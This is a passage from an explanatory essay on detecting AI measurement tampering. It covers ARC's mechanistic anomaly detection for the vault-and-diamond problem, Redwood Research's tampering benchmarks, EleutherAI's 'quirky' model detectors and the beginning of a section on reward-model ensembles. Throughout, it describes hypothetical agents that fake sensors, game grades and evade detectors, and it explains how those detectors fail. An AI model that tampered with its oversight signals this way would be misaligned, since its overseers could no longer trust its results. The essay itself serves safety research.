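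Natural selection also favoured rats that relied on signs that tracked real snakes, because a snake could kill a rat whether or not the rat had noticed any sign of it. The vault's agent, by contrast, is graded on the sensor readings. If it fools all three sensors in use, training rewards it exactly as if the diamond were safe, and changing the sensors the next night doesn't correct that grade.

Rotation can still make tampering harder if the agent doesn't know which sensors the designers will draw. Suppose, as before, that each fake works 90% of the time and honest work succeeds 60% of the time. The agent gets a good grade after a theft only if its fakes work on all three sensors drawn.

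| Sensors the agent tries to fake, out of 30 (illustrative) | Chance that the draw includes only those sensors | Chance of a good grade after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 11% | 8% |
| 27 | 72% | 53% |
| 29 | 90% | 66% |
| 30 | 100% | 73% |

Tampering becomes better than honest work only if the agent can reach at least 29 of the thirty sensors. If it can reach all thirty, the draw protects the diamond much less than grading on every sensor would, because the chance of faking all thirty successfully is only about 4%. A secret draw is therefore most useful when the designers can't read every sensor each night, or when they keep some sensors where the agent can't reach them. If the agent learns the draw before it acts, it needs to fake only three sensors, and its chance of a good grade is 73% no matter how many others the designers own.

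## Defining the target as the common cause of the channels

Whether designers add channels, hide some of them or rotate them, the agent's grade still depends only on the readings. Under "all positive", the grade reflects only whether every reading was good that night, not why the readings agreed. On an ordinary night, the camera and the pressure plate agree because both respond to the same diamond. The diamond's safety is their *common cause*, the state of the world that makes several channels agree when nobody has tampered with them. If designers could make the common cause the target, an agent couldn't reach it by faking every reading.

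Christiano, working with Mark Xu, described a way to do this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". When the vault's predictor forecasts good readings for a plan, the designers look at the predictor's internal computation to find out why.

### The normal reason for a good reading

The method starts from *trusted episodes*, training cases where the overseers are confident that no tampering occurred. In these episodes, the predictor forecasts a specific pattern, in which cameras at different angles show consistent views of a diamond that barely moves. ARC wants a *mechanistic* explanation that derives this pattern from the network's weights and inputs, rather than the explanation that training rewarded accurate forecasts and real diamonds behave this way. A simple predictor might treat the diamond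 as a basic object that stays put by assumption. A more detailed one might model atoms and the light they reflect, so that the diamond's stability follows from its physics.

ARC hopes to formalise a mechanistic explanation, which doesn't have to be a proof, as a *heuristic argument*. This kind of argument estimates a quantity by presuming that its parts are independent, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection.

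For each new plan, the designers check whether the normal explanation still accounts for the good readings. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The normal explanation for the unchanged image is that the same atoms stayed in place, but this time the image is unchanged because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because it withstands small disturbances, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

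*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A freak storm is an unusual input, but it might not change the predictor's reasoning about the diamond, while a night that looks routine might involve replayed footage.

### How much of the agreement to explain

A large network probably forecasts good readings for many reasons, so ARC treats the explanation as a collection of parts. The designers don't know which parts describe tampering, but if they chose the trusted episodes carefully, they know that tampering accounts for very little of the agreement in them. They choose a small fraction, ε, that is larger than tampering's share. Any selection of parts that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the agreement is *plausibly good*, meaning it could be the full set of legitimate reasons. The designers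 flag a new plan if some plausibly good selection fails to account for its good readings.

Here is an illustrative breakdown for the vault. Tampering has a share even in trusted episodes because the overseers may miss a case and the predictor may assign it some probability on nights when none occurs.

| Reason the camera and plate both report success | Share of the agreement in trusted episodes |
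|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 97% |
| The lock stops a thief | 2.5% |
| A trapdoor stops a thief | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with both channels | 0.1% |

If ε is 0.05%, every plausibly good selection must include tampering, because leaving it out would lose 0.1% of the agreement. The method then accepts tampering as a normal reason. If ε is 0.2%, a selection can leave out tampering but not the trapdoor, so the designers flag the right plans. If ε is 1%, a selection can leave out both, and the designers also flag plans that use the trapdoor.

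The designers therefore need ε to lie between tampering's share and the share of the rarest good reason, but such a value may not exist. In Christiano's extreme example, a model has a billion equally important reasons for expecting the diamond to stay put, and ε is one in a billion. A selection can leave out any one of those reasons, so the method can't distinguish that reason from tampering. Designers could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they normally do.

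The parts also have to be fairly coarse. If the designers could split the lock's share into thousands of parts like "the lock stops a thief on a wet Tuesday", some plausibly good selection of parts would leave out whatever happened tonight. ARC wants choosing parts to be like picking terms from a sum, without the freedom to accept or reject individual cases.

A defence that never operated in the trusted episodes poses a more serious problem. Its share is zero, so a selection can leave it out at any ε. An AI that invents a new way to stop a thief will look as suspicious as one that rigs the camera. Christiano thinks the method could still be useful, since an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms might find plans that no person could have designed. But part of the appeal of a capable AI is that it can protect the diamond in ways nobody has tried.

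### Why one channel cannot mark the target

A single camera gives the designers no way to fix this. On a normal night, the diamond's safety causes light to reach the lens, which causes a signal in a wire, which causes a reading. As with Cohen's near and far models, ordinary episodes don't show which of these points the designers mean. If they mean the signal in the wire, a photograph over the lens is enough to meet the goal. If they mean something before the diamond's safety, such as "nobody tried to steal it", a successful defence won't count. ARC concludes that the normal reason for one sensor's reading can't be used to distinguish between points along the same causal path.

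The pressure plate has a separate causal path, from the diamond's safety through its weight to an electrical signal. The light doesn't affect the plate, and the weight doesn't affect the lens. If we trace the two readings back along their paths, the first point they share is the diamond's safety. Two channels can therefore identify a point that neither could alone, much as two bearings fix a ship's position.

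Christiano considers three ways for both channels to report success:

| What happens | What produces the camera's reading | What produces the plate's reading | First shared point, tracing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Light from the diamond | The diamond's weight | The diamond is safe |
| A clever defence stops a thief | Light from the diamond | The diamond's weight | The diamond is safe |
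| A robber takes the diamond and tampers with both channels | A false image | A false weight | The robber's tampering |

On a night with no theft and a night when a theft is prevented, the causal paths to the two channels meet at the diamond's safety. These nights differ only in why the diamond was safe, which comes earlier in the causal chain. On a night when both channels are faked, neither path passes through the diamond's safety. "All positive" gives all three nights the same grade.

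Defining the target this way gives the second channel a role that it doesn't have when it only adds readings to a list. Dretske's argument from several routes also relies on the routes meeting at an object, but ARC adds a procedure for checking whether they did on a particular night.

### The procedure

The designers first consider every selection of parts that explains at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the channels in the trusted episodes. For a new plan, they keep only the selections that explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading, each taken on its own. Among those, they find the selection that explains the least of the *correlation* between the two readings. If that selection leaves the correlation unexplained, they flag the plan.

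The requirement to account for each reading separately rescues the clever defence. Christiano breaks the explanation into links between events. Some links concern a single reading, such as "The diamond is safe, so the camera looks good." Others concern correlation, such as the link from variation in whether the diamond is safe to covariance between the camera and the plate, which measures how far the two readings rise and fall together.

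On the night of the clever defence, any permitted selection must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because without it neither reading is explained. It must also include the link from variation in the diamond's safety to covariance between the readings, because that link accounts for nearly all their agreement in the trusted episodes. Together, these links explain why both readings are good that night. The designers don't flag the plan, even though the defence hardly ever operated in training.

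On the night of the robbery, a selection can explain the camera's reading by including the link "the robber tampers, so the camera looks good", and the plate's reading by including a similar link. It need not include the link from variation in *tampering* to covariance, because that link accounts for less than ε of the agreement in the trusted episodes and neither reading depends on it. The selection that omits this link explains both readings but not why they match, so the designers flag the plan.

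The two faked readings match so well because the tamperer is a shared cause of both. A rule that required only some shared cause would therefore accept coordinated tampering. ARC's procedure works only because the trusted episodes establish *which* shared cause normally produces the agreement. If tampering accounted for more than ε of the agreement in those episodes, every selection would have to include tampering's link to covariance, and the tamperer would count as a legitimate common cause.

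ARC proposes a test problem with the same structure in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern of cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Each of two sensors monitors one cell. In the training data, whenever the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has crossed both. An agent that can launch gliders from the edge could produce the same readings with two separate gliders. The agent would then be the common cause of the two signals, even though no single glider had crossed both sensors.

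The procedure has two requirements. First, the trusted episodes must include some thefts that both channels report. If the diamond is safe on 90% of nights and both channels are perfectly accurate, the covariance between their readings is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the diamond is safe every night, the readings never change, so their covariance is zero and there is no correlation to explain. Second, the full explanation must already contain a link for the new defence, even if that link played almost no part in training. If the predictor's forecast depends on reasoning that the explanation doesn't cover, no selection can account for the separate readings, and the procedure gives no answer.

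### Which channels fix which target

The number of channels matters less for this method than the places where their paths meet. Some illustrative combinations show how the target moves:

| Channels | First shared point | A fake that shares this point |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and plate, both sending data through one recorder | The recorder's output | Any record inserted at the recorder |
| Two cameras with separate recorders | Light from the pedestal | Anything that looks right from both angles |
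| Camera and plate with separate recorders | An object with the right look and weight | A replica with that look and weight |
| Camera, plate and a probe that measures heat conduction | An object that also conducts heat like diamond | A replica made of a similar material |

Adding a new kind of channel can move the common cause closer to what the designers want. If the added channel shares a recorder with the others, however, the common cause stays at a point that an agent can fake in one step. Readings from earlier nights may also help rule out replicas. Tonight's readings normally match last week's because the same diamond has stayed on the pedestal, but a replica's readings match because somebody copied the original.

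If the agent learns its goal from grades, however, the check's result could become another record. Designers might add "the method did not flag this plan" to the conditions for a good grade, but a goal that points at the final score would cover that condition too. The check would still be harder to fool than a camera, because it examines the predictor's reasoning about a plan before anyone carries the plan out. Christiano's own use avoids most of this problem because the designers write the criterion themselves instead of hoping that the agent learns it. A planner would choose among plans for which the predictor forecasts a safe diamond and for which no plausibly good selection leaves that forecast unexplained.

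### The primality test

The procedure assumes that someone can tell the diamond's safety and the robber's tampering apart by examining the predictor. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, the Alignment Research Center uses an example from number theory to explain why that might be impossible in practice.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a at random and checks whether a^n leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes. The number 15 fails for a = 2, because 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8. Some composite numbers pass for a particular a, but most of them fail for a second value. *Carmichael numbers* are composite and pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17.

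Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n passes for every a if no prime divides it more than once and, for each prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because the only prime that divides it is itself. The Carmichael number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) meets it by coincidence, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

These coincidences are rare among randomly chosen numbers, but a search can find them. Suppose someone wants a prime above 3 that is divisible by 3, and defines "prime" as passing the Fermat test for every a. No such prime exists, so the search returns 561. Similarly, when honest success is difficult, a search for good readings may return one of the rare plans that produce them by tampering, even if nothing in the system distinguishes tampering from success.

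If each value of a counts as a channel, 561 would pass as prime on a thousand channels. Repeating the same test doesn't protect against a number that passes for every a, but a different kind of test does. The Rabin–Miller test starts with 2^560, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and keeps halving the exponent. The exponent 280 also gives 1, but 140 gives 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560, so 561 is composite.

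A better test exists, but for many years mathematicians knew no reliable and efficient way to catch the Fermat test's exceptions. Christiano worries that training could likewise find a way to predict good readings without finding a way to distinguish the reasons for them. He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart. Even so, he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

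Such a failure would affect many methods besides ARC's. A reporter that answers questions about the diamond would fail too, because rewarding honest answers can't teach gradient descent a distinction it has no way to compute. Examining the network by other means wouldn't help either. But the analogy may be too pessimistic. Primality is close to a bare fact about a number, whereas a diamond in a vault has many parts and effects that a good predictor must model. Christiano describes a predictor that can't distinguish a room of smiling people from a rigged camera as an extremely weird case, in which the system in some sense doesn't know what is going on.

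### Whether the method restates the problem

A sceptic might say that the method succeeds only by definition. A counterexample would be a case in which the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, yet the normal explanation for good readings still applies. No such case can exist if "the predictor knows" just means that the normal explanation doesn't apply. ARC comes close to this kind of definition when it suggests that we could define a robber's action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

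A definition of this sort wouldn't protect anyone's diamond, as the objection holds. But the objection is weaker against the method as a whole, because researchers can test the method on cases where they already know the mechanism. ARC suggests training a network to behave normally on clean data and to give a chosen output whenever a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, appears. A detector should then recognise when the trigger caused the output, and researchers can check its answers without agreeing on what a network "knows". Failure would count against the method, but until someone defines "explanation" precisely enough to run ARC's procedure, such tests can only assess other detectors with the same aim.

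### Obstacles in realistic vaults

ARC has drawn attention to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, that describe false alarms as one obstacle to its plans. If a thief arrives with an unfamiliar drill and the AI responds in an unfamiliar way, the chain of events may differ from every trusted episode even though the diamond stays in place. Triangulation handles the simple version of this case because both readings still depend on the diamond's safety. The outcome is less clear if the AI must also protect the channels. If a thief tries to rig the camera and the plate and the AI stops him, the two accurate readings share two causes, the diamond and the AI's intervention.

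Another way to use the relation between channels is to remove a step from the AI's plan and check whether the channels still agree. If the plan is to lock the door and post a guard, removing either step may let a thief succeed, but the camera and plate will both show the theft. If the plan is to fake both channels, removing the step that fakes the plate produces a good image but a bad weight. Contradictory readings from a partial plan would therefore suggest tampering, even when the complete plan produces perfect agreement.

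This test has weaknesses. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion possible subsets of steps, so designers would need an efficient way to search them. An AI could also evade the test by hiring one person to do all the tampering, because leaving out the hiring step would make both channels show the theft, just as in an honest plan that fails. To expose the tampering, the designers would have to remove part of the *explanation*, such as "the hired person will fake the plate", and nobody has shown how to do that reliably. The test can also flag honest plans. If a thief is attacking both channels and the AI defends them, leaving out only the defence of the plate produces contradictory readings.

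An agent with a record-pointing goal guards the diamond in training and tampers later for the same purpose, so an explanation based only on the agent's purpose would be the same both times. To detect the change, the explanation has to trace the physical events between the agent's choice and the readings.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC's recent work has concentrated on an earlier step, explaining what a network does at all. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives a personal account of this work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Much of it concerns a conjecture called the *Matching Sampling Principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is to run it on many random inputs. The conjecture is that, for any architecture, some method that works from the weights does at least as well, on average over randomly chosen networks.

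ARC has found a method that beats sampling for simple neural networks called multilayer perceptrons. The method, *cumulant propagation*, uses statistics such as averages and covariances for one layer to calculate the next layer's. In a 2022 post, Christiano said triangulation with two channels looked plausible for this technique. ARC has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random perceptrons. But random networks haven't been trained on anything about diamonds or cameras, so this work is still far from explaining why a trained model predicts that two channels will agree.

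Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He still thinks it would be valuable because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because somebody hacked the cameras.

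He also describes a difficulty that resembles the primality test. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a trained network's weights were scrambled this way, examining them wouldn't show why it made its forecasts. ARC plans to get around this by recording each new structure in the network as it forms during training.

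In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned as ARC's executive director, writes that he still believes explanations of a network's behavior would help designers define training objectives in terms of the causes of the patterns they observe. ARC hasn't spent much time developing that idea recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the main bottleneck. Its plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less likely than not, is that finding an explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

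## Experiments on telling real agreement from faked agreement

Nobody can yet run ARC's procedure on a trained network, but researchers have tested cruder methods that look inside a model for signs of tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported what they describe as the first experiments to build on ARC's idea.

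The experiments start with a language model that has learned to predict several measurements of an outcome, including faked ones. They then test whether this model can be turned into a detector that separates fake positives from *real positives*, in which every measurement shows success because the outcome occurred. The detector has to learn this without labelled examples of fake positives.

### Why several channels might help

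Roger and colleagues give two reasons why this might be easier than extracting other kinds of hidden knowledge from a model. Both apply only when there is more information than a single yes-or-no reading.

One reason is that failed tampering often leaves inconsistent readings, whereas after a failed attempt to guard the diamond, every channel shows the loss. A detector that learns from failed tampering might also recognise tampering that succeeded.

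The other reason is that faked agreement has different causes from real agreement, which is also the idea behind ARC's triangulation. Roger and colleagues illustrate it with "Rob the Robot", who understands how the predictor works in trusted episodes but knows nothing else. On a night when the readings are real, Rob can follow how the predictor arrives at a good camera reading and guess that the plate will report success too. When both channels are fake, the predictor arrives at the camera's reading in a way he has never seen, so he can't guess the plate's.

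Either reason could fail. If all the vault's readings pass through one recorder, an attack on the recorder may fake all of them or none, so a failed attack would leave no inconsistency. The predictor might also forecast each channel separately, without inferring whether the diamond is there. Inconsistent readings are also a poor guide when someone other than the AI is tampering, because a night when the AI successfully defends its cameras could easily have ended in conflicting footage too.

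Several channels can come from one device. A single video contains enough detail to reveal inconsistencies in a poor fake, so one camera may provide some of the same evidence as several simple sensors.

### The four datasets

Each case in the benchmark consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that the detector never sees in training. In the *trusted set*, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted set* covers a wider range of cases, including some fake positives. This split imitates an AI that first learns from human demonstrations, which people understand, and then, through reinforcement learning, develops behaviour that is harder to understand.

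| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | Whether the vault reports a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond" | A diamond object is still in the vault |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to earn a set profit by a deadline | Whether an auditor would confirm the profit on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking transactions | The account really holds the money |
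| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional instructions for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | The original passage meets the last condition on the list |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, 5 to 10 tests and a proposed solution | Whether each test passes | The solution is correct |

The researchers assembled the diamond programs from action templates. The trusted programs use only the 29 easy templates, which never produce good readings when the diamond is gone. The untrusted programs also use 76 harder ones. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has changed the vault's code to report the right shine and name. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted ones, 8,000 are real positives,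 2,000 are fake positives, 3,000 have mixed readings and 7,000 have no good readings.

For the generated stories, the language model GPT-4 wrote the plans, predicted what the auditor would find and judged whether the money would really be in the account, so the "truth" in this dataset is GPT-4's opinion. The trusted stories use very simple English. In some untrusted stories, the AI earns its profits by hacking or forgery, which makes a real success sound like tampering. In others, outside hackers try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its target.

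The text properties dataset is the most convoluted. In one case, the last instruction is to add joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference if the passage contains an example. The passage contains no example, but earlier instructions call for happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film, so all three measurements come out positive anyway.

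Function correctness is closest to a problem programmers already face. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted functions have at most four lines, and the researchers removed any short function that was wrong but passed some of its tests.

### The score and the baselines

Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. This is a form of *AUROC*, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect separation scores 1, and a detector that usually ranks fakes above real positives scores below 0.5. They also trained detectors on the true labels to estimate the best achievable score.

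The experiments included two simple baselines for comparison. One trains the model only on trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements are positive. Because the measurements match the outcome in those cases, the model might learn to predict the outcome itself. The other trains the model on both trusted and untrusted cases to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive. This model learns to predict the record, so it can rank real positives above fakes only if it happens to be more confident about the real ones.

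### The techniques

Three of the main techniques add a *probe* to the model trained on both sets. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and doesn't change the model.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases with mixed readings. It leaves out every untrusted case in which the readings agree, because the designers don't know which of those are fake. The designers then apply the probe to the untrusted positives and treat the ones that most resemble the mixed cases as probable fakes.

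*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, but the fakes may look more unusual and so be easier to distinguish from the trusted positives.

Real and fake positives look the same in the composite record, so *Probing after concept erasure* (PACE) tries to remove information about the record before training a probe. It calculates the average difference in activations between untrusted cases with all-positive readings and the other untrusted cases, and removes that difference from every case. A probe then learns to predict success on the trusted set from what remains. If the information about the record is gone, the probe may have to use information about the outcome.

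*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model instead of adding a probe. The model is still trained on the separate measurements in every case, but not on the combined result for untrusted cases where all the measurements are positive. Suppose the model infers both whether the diamond is present and whether each channel has been faked. It needs the signs of tampering to predict the separate measurements, but it may never learn to use them to predict the combined result, in which case that prediction would depend on whether the diamond is present.

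Of the three probes, only probing for evidence depends on disagreement between measurements for its training. Exclusion fine-tuning also uses the separate measurements. Dirtiness probing and PACE need only the combined result, although both are applied to a model that has learned to predict each measurement.

### How well the techniques worked

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. PACE did better than exclusion fine-tuning on average, but its results seemed less consistent across versions of the dataset. All four beat the baselines.

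| Dataset | Most successful approach | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Probing for evidence | All four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence | Dirtiness probing and PACE were somewhat worse; exclusion fine-tuning failed |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence | Dirtiness probing also beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | The simple baselines | No technique beat them |

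Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. In their main account, they say that no technique comes close to the detector trained on true labels, but in their summary table they say that four do. The gap is fairly small, since probing for evidence scores 0.93 and no detector can score above 1, which puts it at most 0.07 below the detector trained on true labels. Probing for evidence still puts about 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

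The paper's discussion also says that techniques almost match the ceiling, a detector trained on true labels, on the generated stories. The detailed results contradict this: that detector was nearly perfect, and every other technique fell well short of it. Some baselines scored well below 0.5 on this dataset because what they had learned from the simple trusted stories led them to rank fake successes above real ones.

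To use a detector, designers must choose a score below which they reject a case. Roger and colleagues chose this threshold for the diamond dataset by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for the presumed fakes and one for the presumed real successes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through. Probing for evidence let through 3.8%, and dirtiness probing let through 3.5%. This method requires no true labels, but it may work less well when different kinds of tampering produce different clusters of scores.

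The diamond detectors performed about as well on programs with tampering actions they hadn't seen in training. They also did about as well when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. The researchers take this as a hint that the models mostly used patterns in the data that don't require knowledge of Python. Such patterns may not exist outside artificially generated programs.

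Two choices may make the results look better than they would in practice. The researchers used the hidden labels to decide which techniques to feature, though not to train them. They also excluded cases from the diamond test set if the diamond was present and all readings were good, but at least one reading would have been good without it. A vault AI that guarded the diamond but also rigged a camera would produce such a case. The researchers reasoned that designers could discourage tampering by rejecting these cases as well.

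### What the separate readings contributed

The techniques generally did better on datasets that had the two properties that Roger and colleagues hoped to use:

| Dataset | Failed tampering leaves evidence | Faked agreement comes about differently |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Yes, but less realistically | Yes |
| Generated stories | Yes | Yes |
| Text properties | No | Probably |
| Function correctness | No | Unclear |

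In the text properties experiment, measurements often conflict by chance, so a conflict isn't strong evidence of tampering. In the function correctness experiment, an honest mistake can make a program fail one test and pass another. A model might also predict each test's result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without computing whether the whole function is correct. There would then be no common cause for a detector to find.

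Four datasets aren't enough to establish that these properties explain the results. Probing for evidence beat the baselines on text properties, where failed tampering leaves no clear evidence. Another likely explanation for the failure on function correctness is that the model was poor at predicting both the test results and whether the function was correct.

The diamond scores also give little reason to think the separate readings contributed much to the success. Dirtiness probing ignores disagreement between the readings and still scored only 0.02 less than probing for evidence. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89, but a simpler version that left out the untrusted positives entirely scored 0.90, so training on the separate readings in those cases didn't help, even though those readings were central to the argument for the technique. On the generated stories, probing for evidence had a clearer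 advantage.

These experiments compare techniques, not numbers of channels, so they don't measure how much a fourth channel would add to three. A rough calculation suggests one way it could help. Probing for evidence needs examples of tampering that only partly succeeded, and extra channels make partial success more common. If the agent fakes n channels independently and each fake works with probability p, the chance of mixed readings is

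1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each fake works | Mixed readings per 1,000 attempts, 3 channels | 10 channels | 30 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 651 | 958 |
| 99% | 30 | 96 | 260 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 30 |

In these illustrative figures, extra channels have a benefit that doesn't depend on making the record-pointing goal longer to describe. Even if the agent has that goal, its failed attempts at tampering give the designers data for a detector, but it produces less of this data as it gets better at tampering. The diamond dataset has three mixed cases for every two fake positives, about what an agent would produce if each of its three fakes worked 73% of the time. If each worked 99% of the time, there would be about three mixed cases for every 97 fake positives.

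Training would make mixed cases even rarer, because they earn bad grades under "all positive". Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage examples of partial tampering, which may be feasible even when faking every channel is too hard. Designers could also retrain the model with a smaller penalty for inconsistent readings and let it produce examples in a safer setting. Either kind of example might differ from what a careful agent would attempt, so a detector trained on them could miss that agent's tampering.

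### When the probe learns to predict what overseers will notice

Roger and colleagues found a serious weakness in probing for evidence. When they stated in each generated story whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering, the technique stopped working, even though the stories now contained more information.

Their explanation is that the probe learned to answer "Would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "Is there any tampering?" Both questions have the same answer throughout the probe's training data, because the trusted cases contain no tampering and show no evidence of it, while the mixed cases contain tampering that the overseer can see. The answers differ only when tampering succeeds completely, which is when the designers need the detector.

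The detector therefore faces the same problem as the reporter, which could become either a direct translator or a human simulator. Adding channels gives the detector more examples of visible tampering to learn from, but they don't distinguish between the two questions.

Much better results came from training an entire model to recognise evidence of tampering, starting from its state before it had learned to predict measurements. Some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on the altered stories. The researchers presume that learning to predict the measurements had made the original model track whether the auditor would notice anything. They consider the altered stories unrealistic, since a real plan wouldn't include a description of the evidence it would leave. But a capable predictor might infer this, and the same failure could then occur without the description.

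### Detecting a different process behind the same answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested whether a detector can recognise when a model is producing its answers in an unusual way. The experiments had no separate channels that could agree or disagree, but they are relevant to the second hope behind the benchmark, that a good reading with an unusual origin looks different inside the model.

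The researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice". They trained the same models to use a faulty rule, which sometimes gave the right answer anyway, when the name was one like "Bob". The detectors learned what normal activations looked like from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with unfamiliar names.

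In an earlier project, the research group EleutherAI used only the names Alice and Bob, and reported that a simple detector reached an average score of 0.95. A detector could do well on that test by recognising the name alone. When the group used sixteen names of each type in its later project, scores fell on many of the question sets.

The best method on Mistral averaged 0.94 there and 0.79 on Llama. It had access to a collection of unlabelled test cases, which designers would have only after unusual behaviour had already occurred. Among detectors that judged each new case without such a collection, the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

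These averages combine very different results for different subjects. Most detectors did well on arithmetic, with average scores between 0.86 and 0.97 for each type of problem. On questions about whether a text's tone was positive or negative, the averages were 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing, although Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

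The most encouraging result for the vault comes from questions on which Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer. A detector given only the answers couldn't distinguish the methods, just as someone with only the composite record couldn't distinguish a safe diamond from a complete fake. The detector that used unlabelled test cases still scored 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama for these questions. But both models had learned to treat the names as two groups, so the detector may have detected only which group a name belonged to, not how the model reached its answer.

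Detectors can share weaknesses, as can the channels they are meant to check, so using several added less than their number might suggest. Scores from two detectors that applied different calculations to the same activations had a correlation of 0.97 across the question sets and layers. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison. But averaging the scores from these two approaches gave 0.84 in EleutherAI's earlier experiments, compared with 0.87 for the activations alone.

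### Tasks without good measurements, and agents that try to evade detection

Roger and colleagues assume that designers can build measurements that are reliable unless somebody tampers with them. This may be impossible for many of the most important tasks. The assumption is easier to meet for a power plant, because its operators can check in many ways whether it is generating electricity. If an AI buys electricity and resells it as the plant's own, good instruments should reveal this unless the AI tampers with them.

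Research is much harder to measure. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI systems working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If people can recognise only a complete solution, they can't reliably measure the intermediate work. Even a perfect tampering detector wouldn't reveal that an AI was avoiding useful research. The researchers still think checking concrete, short-term outcomes would be enough for many tasks. Their case is strongest where an outcome has several physical effects that people can observe soon after the AI acts, and weakest where the only available channels are different people's opinions of the same work.

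The benchmark's most important limit is that no AI was trying to earn a reward from its cases, so none had a reason to evade detection. The researchers wrote the tampering actions for the diamond programs, and GPT-4 wrote the stories about AIs that deceive auditors. If designers used a detector's output in grading, training could favour forms of tampering that the detector missed. Roger and colleagues recommend testing this with reinforcement learning, and they expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering.

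An experiment with images gives some idea of how a detector copes with inputs designed to mislead a model. EleutherAI tested one of its detectors on *adversarial images*, pictures altered to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks. The researchers did not test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

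## What happens when models are trained against several graders

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the graders reward, including answers they reward by mistake, so a model can learn to get past them. No model was being trained against the detectors in the earlier experiments. In several studies since 2023, researchers have added graders to the training of language models and measured whether the models still exploited the graders' mistakes.

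### Ensembles of reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. A language model then trains on the reward model's scores. If training goes on long enough, the scores usually keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. An *ensemble* uses several reward models instead of one and combines their scores with an aggregation rule.

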